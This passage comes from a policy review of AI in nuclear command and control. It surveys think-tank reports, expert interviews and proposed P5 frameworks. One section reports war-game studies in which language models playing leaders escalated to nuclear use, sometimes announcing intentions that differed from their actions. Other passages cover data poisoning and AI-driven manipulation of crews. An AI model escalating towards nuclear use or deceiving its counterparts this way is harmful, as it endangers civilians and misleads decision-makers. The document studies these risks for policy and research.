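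They expected cybersecurity and decision support, including tools within early warning, to come first, and that forecast has held up fairly well. Participants in workshops held by the Federation of American Scientists (2025) said that AI was already part of some nuclear command systems, mainly in early warning and signal processing. Scharre and Depp (2026), in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, mention continuing work on AI for NC3 cybersecurity. They add that nuclear operations are "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon to planning, intelligence analysis and office work. Three months earlier, Admiral Correll had said that AI was integral to Strategic Command's mission. That sounds more ambitious, but both statements can be true if the command mostly uses the same analytical tools as the rest of the military.

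In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Stability* (2024), Scharre and Depp argued, much like Hruby and Miller, that well-designed AI could reduce nuclear risk by improving warning and protecting the ability to retaliate. They also called for clearer American policy and broad international agreement. By 2026 they saw only modest progress, mainly China's acceptance of human control.

*Averting AI Armageddon* (2025), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, ties the danger to three factors: what role people have, how far the AI becomes a single point of failure, and whether AI favours attackers or defenders. This corrects a weakness in NTI's chart, where each use has a fixed place. A program that checks radar data alongside an older system is much safer than the same program after the older system has gone, yet NTI's chart would put both in the "early warning"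 box. CNAS also recommends that the US government develop criteria, which no list of uses can provide, for exactly when and how to keep humans in the loop.

### The disagreement over decision support

In their summary, Hruby and Miller call AI decision support relatively low in risk and likely to be stabilising. They are more guarded in their later comparison, where they advise states to consider the risks closely before building it for nuclear weapons. Saltini, by contrast, rates the impact of using AI to suggest courses of action in a crisis as high.

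The difference is partly due to how the terms are defined. Impact is the harm a wrong output could cause, whereas risk also depends on how often wrong outputs occur. A tool that almost never failed could have high impact but low risk.

The assumptions about the tool also differ. Hruby and Miller use "decision support" to cover both describing a situation and proposing responses. Their best example is of describing a situation. Software might establish that no massive attack is under way and that panic is spreading through social media, which would ease the pressure to launch. They also assume careful design, quick validation of data and new training for users. Saltini has in mind an opaque model that may invent facts, and a leader under stress who may accept them.

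Proposing responses is harder than describing events. Hruby and Miller imagined a system that plays against itself to predict the next several steps of a conflict. That method works in the board game Go, where the rules are fixed and the program can check who won. There is no comparable way to check whether a simulated adversary in a crisis behaves like a real one. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) describes a King's College London study in which language models used nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of simulated crises. Models might behave differently if trained for this task, but a simulated opponent that used nuclear weapons that often would make escalation look almost inevitable to the leader the system was meant to help.

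The risk also depends on how much time people have to check an AI's output. Presenters at the Federation of American Scientists' workshops were more concerned about outputs meant for a rapid decision than about outputs that people could check without time pressure. In *AI Can Play a Limited but Crucial Role With Nuclear Weapons*, written for the conservative Heritage Foundation, Peters (2026) makes a similar distinction. He wants the Pentagon to use language models to understand how conflicts escalate, but thinks the risks of reducing human involvement in launch decisions probably outweigh the benefits. Hruby and Miller's "low risk" rating is reasonable for a planner who has months to check the output, but Saltini's rating is the safer guide for a president who has 15 minutes.

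### Interviews with 32 experts

NTI's next large study dealt mainly with commercial technology outside the nuclear command system. Shaw, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Nuclear Security Implications of AI and Emerging Technologies*, interviewed 32 specialists for FutureSafe, NTI's new programme on AI and emerging technology. They asked six questions:

- What risks of nuclear use arise when AI converges with other new technologies?
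- What opportunities arise for preventing nuclear use?
- In what ways might the combination make nuclear use more or less likely?
- How far are the people responsible for nuclear forces and policy considering these effects?
- What deserves more attention, in the United States and globally?
- Who should make which investments and develop which rules?

Shaw and colleagues do not claim a consensus. They report what "several" or "numerous" interviewees said but give no counts, so a reader cannot tell how many shared any one concern. The interviewees included two retired admirals (Winnefeld was one), the director of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory and a handful of experts from outside the United States. The interviews are a good source of ideas, but they are not an independent check on NTI's earlier work because the interviewees also included Hruby, NTI's co-chair Ernest Moniz, the head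 of FutureSafe, and Ray Rothrock, a venture investor who helped to fund the study.

The first of the three risks is that nuclear forces become vulnerable in new ways, especially through the people who run them. Phones, apps and cameras leave behind data that the study calls "digital exhaust". An adversary could buy or steal it, identify missile crews and maintenance staff, and use AI to send each of them tailored lies, threats or distractions. One interviewee described "digital decimation", a campaign prepared over years that would cut a country's ability to retaliate by 10 per cent or more. Existing screening is designed to find people with poor judgement or something to hide, so it does little against an enemy who targets thousands of reliable people at once.

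The evidence for this threat is mostly indirect. Ukrainian missiles killed 89 Russian soldiers on New Year's Day 2023 after, according to Moscow, their phones gave away their position. This shows that data can reveal where troops are, but it doesn't show that messages can stop them from doing their jobs. Shaw and colleagues also state that a computer that has observed 500 of a person's actions on social media can predict that person's behaviour better than their spouse can. The research they cite concerned judgements of personality, and knowing someone's personality is very different from controlling what they do on duty.

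An adversary could also target leaders, using deepfakes, hacked sensors or poisoned data to make a president believe in an attack that isn't happening, doubt one that is, or lose confidence in the forces that would respond. The human in the loop would still make the decision, but might reason soundly from false premises. One interviewee added that a language model can produce a polished briefing instantly, and a president may assume from the polish that experienced staff have already weighed the contents.

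The second risk is new routes to nuclear use. In June 2025 Ukraine launched drones from trucks parked near five Russian air bases and reportedly damaged or destroyed nuclear-capable bombers. As cheap conventional weapons threaten nuclear forces and commercial satellites take on a larger military role, a government may find it harder to tell whether a nuclear war has begun. The third risk is the spread of nuclear weapons. AI might help a state or group find ways to enrich uranium in small plants that inspectors would miss, although interviewees stressed that building and maintaining an arsenal remains difficult.

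The three opportunities partly mirror these risks. Better sensors and AI could make warnings more trustworthy. Shaw and colleagues suggest that several different models should vote before a system raises an alarm. Voting helps much less if the models can make the same mistake, as is also true of separate sensors, and the models might all be trained on the same artificial examples of a large nuclear attack.

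Another opportunity is to make deterrence more resilient, for instance by replacing a few large military satellites with many small ones. Shirley Ann Jackson, a former president of Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute, proposed placing fake profiles of launch officers in commercial databases, so that attacks on the decoys would warn of attacks on real crews. The last opportunity is arms control. A state might use a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method of proving a fact without revealing anything else, to show that its warheads are in the declared area without giving their exact location. This could make warheads easier to verify, but it would not by itself show what software a command centre runs.

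### Innovation and restraint

Shaw and colleagues recommended that Congress create a National Security Commission on Nuclear Security Innovation, modelled on the AI commission that in 2021 urged Washington to affirm that only humans can authorise nuclear use. The new commission would examine attacks on people and networks, and could draw on a classified fail-safe review that the Pentagon has completed. Shaw and colleagues also recommended that Congress create ways to bring commercial technology into nuclear security faster, including an accelerator modelled on the Space Development Agency.

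They argue that the United States is spending between $1.2 trillion and $1.7 trillion to replace Cold War weapons without asking what preventing nuclear war now requires. This replacement involves more innovation than their argument implies. NTI's *AI & Tech* page notes that 41 of 46 weapons and related systems examined in the modernisation plan will get new or upgraded digital components, so the old designs are already acquiring new software and its weaknesses.

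Innovation in this sense doesn't have to conflict with the ELN's proposed moratorium. Spare satellites, decoy profiles and better inspection tools don't make a president rely on an opaque model to interpret sensor data. AI for attack warning might, and an agency created to deliver technology faster would have little reason to hold it back. Hruby and Miller's advice to test AI in less dangerous systems first would slow such an agency down. Shaw and colleagues call for standards for artificial training data, but they do not say which uses the commission should refuse or who could stop a project that fails its tests. Before funding the accelerator, Congress could reconcile innovation with the moratorium by giving the commission the power to stop such projects.

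NTI planned to test the findings with a group of nuclear and technology experts over the following year. In August 2026 its project page, *The Convergence of AI and Emerging Technologies and Nuclear Security*, still described the group as planned. NTI's current AI work includes new options for nuclear modernisation, a system to spot risky technologies early, and AI agents that measure nuclear and biological risk in real time.

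## The Future of Life Institute's warnings and proposed international framework

FLI released three works on AI in nuclear command between July and November 2023: a literature review, a short film and a set of recommendations to the US government. Only the recommendations are FLI policy.

The Future of Life Institute's literature review, *Risks of Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control and Communications (NC3)* (2023), opens with a notice that it does not reflect FLI's positions. From NTI's ranking, FLI concluded that the vast majority of uses had an uncertain or destabilising effect. Hruby and Miller's own text was more optimistic and expected decision support to be stabilising if states built it carefully. FLI also repeats the US National Security Commission on AI's argument that a joint promise to let only humans authorise nuclear use could help even if nobody can verify it,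 because states that are confident their rivals aren't automating have less reason to automate. However, this argument assumes that states already have the confidence the promise is meant to create.

The film, *Artificial Escalation*, is fiction set in 2032. The United States and China have put AI throughout their nuclear command systems to give commanders better intelligence and more time, and a crisis runs out of control. *'Artificial Escalation'*, an article presenting the film in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, claims that real AI systems reacting to each other could push a crisis further than anyone intended, as trading algorithms did in the stock market's "flash crash" of 2010. It also claims that commanders would defer to the machines and give up control while believing they still had it.

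During the flash crash, an automatic five-second pause in futures trading helped to stop the fall, and exchanges later cancelled many of the worst trades. Nobody can cancel a missile strike afterwards, but a built-in delay might break this kind of loop before a launch.

### The four routes to nuclear war

Hamza Chaudhry and Landon Klein wrote the recommendations, a November 2023 brief called *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (Herbert Lin's work has the same title). They describe four ways in which AI could lead to nuclear war:

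- **AI inside command systems.** Software with almost no real nuclear data to learn from reports something false, and nobody has time to check it. If both sides use such software, each side's system reacts to moves that the other's recommended. Chaudhry and Klein call this artificial escalation, and it is the plot of the film.
- **Surveillance.** A state that believed an adversary could find all its mobile missiles might fire them before it lost them, even if the belief was wrong.
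- **Cyberattack.** Attackers could use AI to find unknown software flaws, to deceive or blackmail people in the chain of command, or to corrupt the data from which military AI learns.
- **Disinformation.** A convincing fake video could suggest that an adversary was about to launch, and leaders might respond before anyone had checked it.

The disinformation route is the least convincing as described. A government that saw a fake launch order would still have satellites and radars showing no missiles. Fakes could do more damage earlier in a crisis by persuading leaders that an attack was likely, which would make a later false alarm easier to believe.

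Chaudhry and Klein asked the US government to:

- prohibit or very tightly restrict AI in the most dangerous military decisions, and require meaningful human control at each step of nuclear decision-making;
- require such control by law for any potentially lethal use of conventional weapons;
- promise never to start a nuclear war, and expand crisis hotlines;
- set an example for other countries, strengthen the NPT and reinforce the norms behind the treaty that bans nuclear weapons;
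- audit, red-team and stress-test military AI before buying it;
- fund research on managing the risks of AI in NC3, including ways to keep decisions at human speed.

The Future of Life Institute also wanted audits and licences for advanced civilian AI. Some of its proposals go far beyond software, such as a promise never to use nuclear weapons first. That would reverse decades of American policy, and few presidents would do it because of AI. Testing AI systems before purchase is the easiest of the six proposals to adopt because it requires neither a treaty nor a new doctrine.

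### Whether people would contradict a launch warning

Chaudhry and Klein doubt that a human in the loop gives much protection. If an AI system reported an enemy launch, they write, "studies suggest it is unlikely that human agents would oppose this conclusion". They name no such study. The nearest footnote, which concerns trust in machines in other fields, cites a 2021 BBC News article.

Anthony Aguirre, FLI's executive director, used nearly the same sentence in a 2025 workshop paper that appears in the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, and Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2025). He did not mention studies and wrote only that it "may prove unlikely" that people would object. He also noted the opposite error, in which sceptical people ignore sound analysis. The paper opens with Stanislav Petrov, who did contradict the machine.

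One officer's decision in 1983 is weak evidence of how often others would do the same. In the ELN's exercises, many players distrusted AI and fell back on older systems. Chaudhry and Klein's claim is plausible for an exhausted officer with three minutes to decide, but they give no evidence about nuclear warning crews. Researchers could test it by showing trained crews false alarms in a simulator and telling some of them that the alarms came from AI.

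The answer might depend on the screen's design. In another paper for the workshop, Jon Wolfsthal, then director of global risk at the Federation of American Scientists, wrote that the same satellite image could be described by a green box reading "missile fueling identified" or a flashing red one reading "missile launch preparation detected".

### Language models in simulated crises

Researchers can test whether AI systems would drive each other towards war by having language models play the leaders. In 2024 Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues gave models control of invented countries. Most models escalated, often suddenly, and in rare cases used nuclear weapons, according to a summary in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026). Three experiments from 2026 used newer models.

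In *AI Arms and Influence*, the King's College London study that produced the 95 per cent figure repeated by AI Frontiers, Payne (2026) ran 21 games between GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. Each model led one of two invented nuclear powers, loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Every turn, it assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's move, announced an intention and chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on cities.

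In 95 per cent of the games, at least one side reached the level that Payne counts as tactical nuclear use. This figure may be too high, because the scale places two threats of strategic attack above a limited nuclear strike, so a model that only made threats could count as having used nuclear weapons. The rates for individual models were lower, at 86 per cent of games for Claude, 79 per cent for Gemini and 64 per cent for GPT-5.2. Live Science's *AI war games almost always escalate to nuclear strikes, simulation shows* reported 75 per cent, which is close to the average of these three rates.

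All-out nuclear war was rare. Gemini chose it once. GPT-5.2 reached it twice, but only because the simulation randomly made some moves more extreme to imitate accidents. No model chose any of the eight options for making concessions.

The set-up encouraged escalation. According to the prompt for one scenario, success required "decisive nuclear action" before the opponent was ready. The side that chose the more extreme action generally gained territory, and a side could win by gaining enough of it. None of the rules for winning counted civilian deaths. Deadlines also seem to have encouraged escalation. GPT-5.2 reached the tactical level in one of its six open-ended games and in all eight with a deadline, although Payne points out that the two groups also used different scenarios.

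Jensen and colleagues, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies and the company Scale AI, asked eight models for advice instead. Experts wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation, and the models picked from fixed lists of options. Varying the countries and wording and repeating the questions produced about 380,000 answers. Every model recommended nuclear use in less than 2 per cent of its escalation answers, but recommended nuclear threats in 8 to 22 per cent. When asked the same escalation question five times, a model gave the same answer every time in only 43 per cent of cases. In 24 per cent, it chose a nuclear option, such as a threat, in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others.

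In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Touchent (2026) tested nine models in scenarios where launching nuclear weapons carried no risk. Only the model's side had them, and using them guaranteed victory. Touchent ran each combination of model, scenario and language 30 times. When the model's side was already winning and had no need to launch, Claude Opus 4.6 never launched in English, while GPT-5.2 always did. Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40 per cent of the English runs but in none of the Japanese ones.

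GPT-5.2 took part in all three experiments:

| Experiment | The model's task | Nuclear use by GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Payne | Lead a country against another model | 64 per cent of games, perhaps including some threats |
| Jensen and colleagues | Recommend one of five actions to a nuclear-armed state | Under 2 per cent of escalation answers |
| Touchent | Make one decision with no possible retaliation | 93 to 100 per cent of runs, depending on scenario and language |

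The results differ too much to use any of the rates as an estimate of what GPT-5.2 would do in a real command centre. OpenAI has since replaced the model, and a military system would have its own instructions, data and tools. Jensen and colleagues had no human answers for comparison, so it is unclear whether experts would have threatened nuclear use less often.

Payne's games give some support to the film's idea of artificial escalation. After one side made a nuclear threat or launched a nuclear strike, the other de-escalated only 25 per cent of the time. In one scenario, however, GPT-5.2 played against itself for 40 turns and neither side went beyond nuclear signalling. None of the three experiments included a person who could accept or reject a model's advice, so they did not test the film's claim about deference.

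### A framework for the P5

The Future of Life Institute's *Framework for Responsible Use of AI in the Nuclear Domain* (2025), co-written with the Strategic Foresight Group, a think tank in Mumbai, proposes terms for an agreement among the P5. From January 2022 to December 2024, the Strategic Foresight Group and the Geneva Centre for Security Policy ran a dialogue among experts from the five countries, with partial funding from FLI. The dialogue began with catastrophic risks in general and narrowed to AI in nuclear command. It included four in-person meetings and consultations with the five countries' disarmament ambassadors. Politicians, military officials, AI specialists and scholars attended the last meeting in Geneva as experts rather than negotiators.

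The framework's principle of human control is more specific than most official promises. States would use AI only to support decisions, and a system that estimates probabilities, such as a missile detector, would need a second source for comparison. States would also keep an air gap, or physical disconnection, between launch command and the systems for early warning and decision support. This would stop a false alarm from causing a launch by itself, although a president could still believe the alarm and order a launch. The air gap would probably also rule out Russia's Perimeter system, if it still works as it did in Soviet times.

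The principle of explainability would require operators to understand how an AI system reached its output. Read strictly, it would exclude large neural networks from NC3, much as the ELN's moratorium would. A third principle is respect for international humanitarian law, including a ban on targeting civilians.

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) and its co-author leave transparency between states for "a distant future". The Strategic Foresight Group's *Roundtable on AI-NC3 Interface* (2024) explains that such transparency would need verification measures that do not seem practical in the short term. However, FLI's web page about the framework lists transparency among the principles that signatories need to accept, which makes the proposal sound stricter than it is.

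The most ambitious part is a ban on offensive AI. The five would promise not to develop, deploy or use AI in NC3 to harm, disrupt or break into one another's nuclear capabilities. They would not falsify data about the readiness of nuclear forces, spread poisoned training data, or launch cyberattacks on NC3 and crisis hotlines. They would also avoid AI that might start a pre-emptive strike because it predicted an attack.

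The list doesn't mention AI that finds hidden missiles, although Chaudhry and Klein had treated it as a separate way that AI could lead to war. In the framework, the Future of Life Institute says this danger applies essentially to China because the other four countries rely much more on submarines. That claim underrates the problem for Russia, which has many mobile launchers on land.

FLI and the Strategic Foresight Group concede that verification would be particularly difficult. The ban raises a problem that the ELN's moratorium did not, because the same program can find software flaws for an owner to fix or an attacker to exploit. An inspector who saw the program would still have to guess the intent behind it. A state might detect an actual intrusion, but accusing another state would mean admitting that someone had breached its own nuclear command system. Spying and preparing an attack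 can also look the same at first. A ban on entering these networks for any purpose would be clearer than a ban on developing AI with hostile intent, but it would require intelligence agencies to give up a valuable target.

Domestically, states would voluntarily audit AI in NC3, test it in war games and protect crisis channels from hackers. They would also research fail-safes, such as several algorithms trained on different data to do the same job. These measures would be useful even if no other country adopted them. But each state would audit itself, and the framework does not require it to share the results.

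Technical experts from the P5 would meet periodically, and senior military leaders and other officials would meet every two years. Governments would add AI to the P5's shared glossary of nuclear terms and develop common standards for testing. They would also set up a fast way to tell one another that an AI system had malfunctioned. That last measure is probably the most valuable, because a state could use it without revealing how the system works.

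A joint political declaration would commit the five nuclear-weapon states to human responsibility for nuclear decisions, including the systems for decision support and communication. FLI and its co-author thought it achievable because the five had "already made such statements individually or in a small group". Russia had made no such statement by early 2025, although its 2026 report to the NPT conference came closer. The proposed wording is also broader than Biden and Xi's promise, and none of the five voted for the General Assembly's similarly broad resolution later in 2025.

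### The roundtables in Washington

FLI also funded two roundtables at the Federation of American Scientists, in February 2025 and February 2026. Many participants came from government, universities and other think tanks, but the roundtables are not independent checks on FLI's views, especially since Aguirre wrote a background paper for the first.

The 30 participants in 2025 found AI most useful where the stakes are low, real data exist and people can supervise it, with maintenance as the standard example. They knew of no official American guidance for judging proposals to add AI to NC3. Much of the existing equipment is too old to run modern AI, which gives the government time to write rules before installing it. The Federation of American Scientists recommended comparing each proposal with alternatives that do not use AI. For example, a change in doctrine might give a president more time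 to decide at less risk than new software.

Participants disagreed about whether AI would provide that time. Some thought faster analysis would give leaders longer to think, while others expected it to speed up the whole conflict. Some thought older national leaders would be wary of AI, but others said that leaders often accept it more readily than their subordinates do. A few hoped AI would correct human bias, despite the general worry about automation bias.

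According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026), the more than 60 people who attended in 2026 reached no single conclusion about whether AI would make nuclear weapons safer or more dangerous. They agreed that the risk varies greatly by use, from lower for research to potentially extreme for decision support. One panellist argued that slowness can prevent escalation by giving diplomats time to talk, a view that is hard to reconcile with the Pentagon's "AI-first" strategy.

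Participants also doubted that governments could copy the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors account for nuclear material. They were discussing AI in general, but their doubts also apply to the 2025 framework, in which FLI proposed an intergovernmental agency for AI in NC3. In a background paper, the nuclear policy analyst Ankit Panda explained that the IAEA can define how much uranium or plutonium matters for a bomb. Nobody can set a comparable threshold of computing power for dangerous AI, because data and training methods matter too. FLI's agency could at first have avoided this problem, since its initial work could be limited to providing training.

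Afterwards the Federation of American Scientists drew up policy options, which individual participants did not necessarily endorse. One would require a new review before a tool built for maintenance or logistics could be used in nuclear decision-making. Another would have the government test operators and AI together under realistic conditions, including false alarms and deliberate manipulation. Such tests could provide evidence, which Chaudhry and Klein lacked, on whether people would contradict a machine's launch warning.
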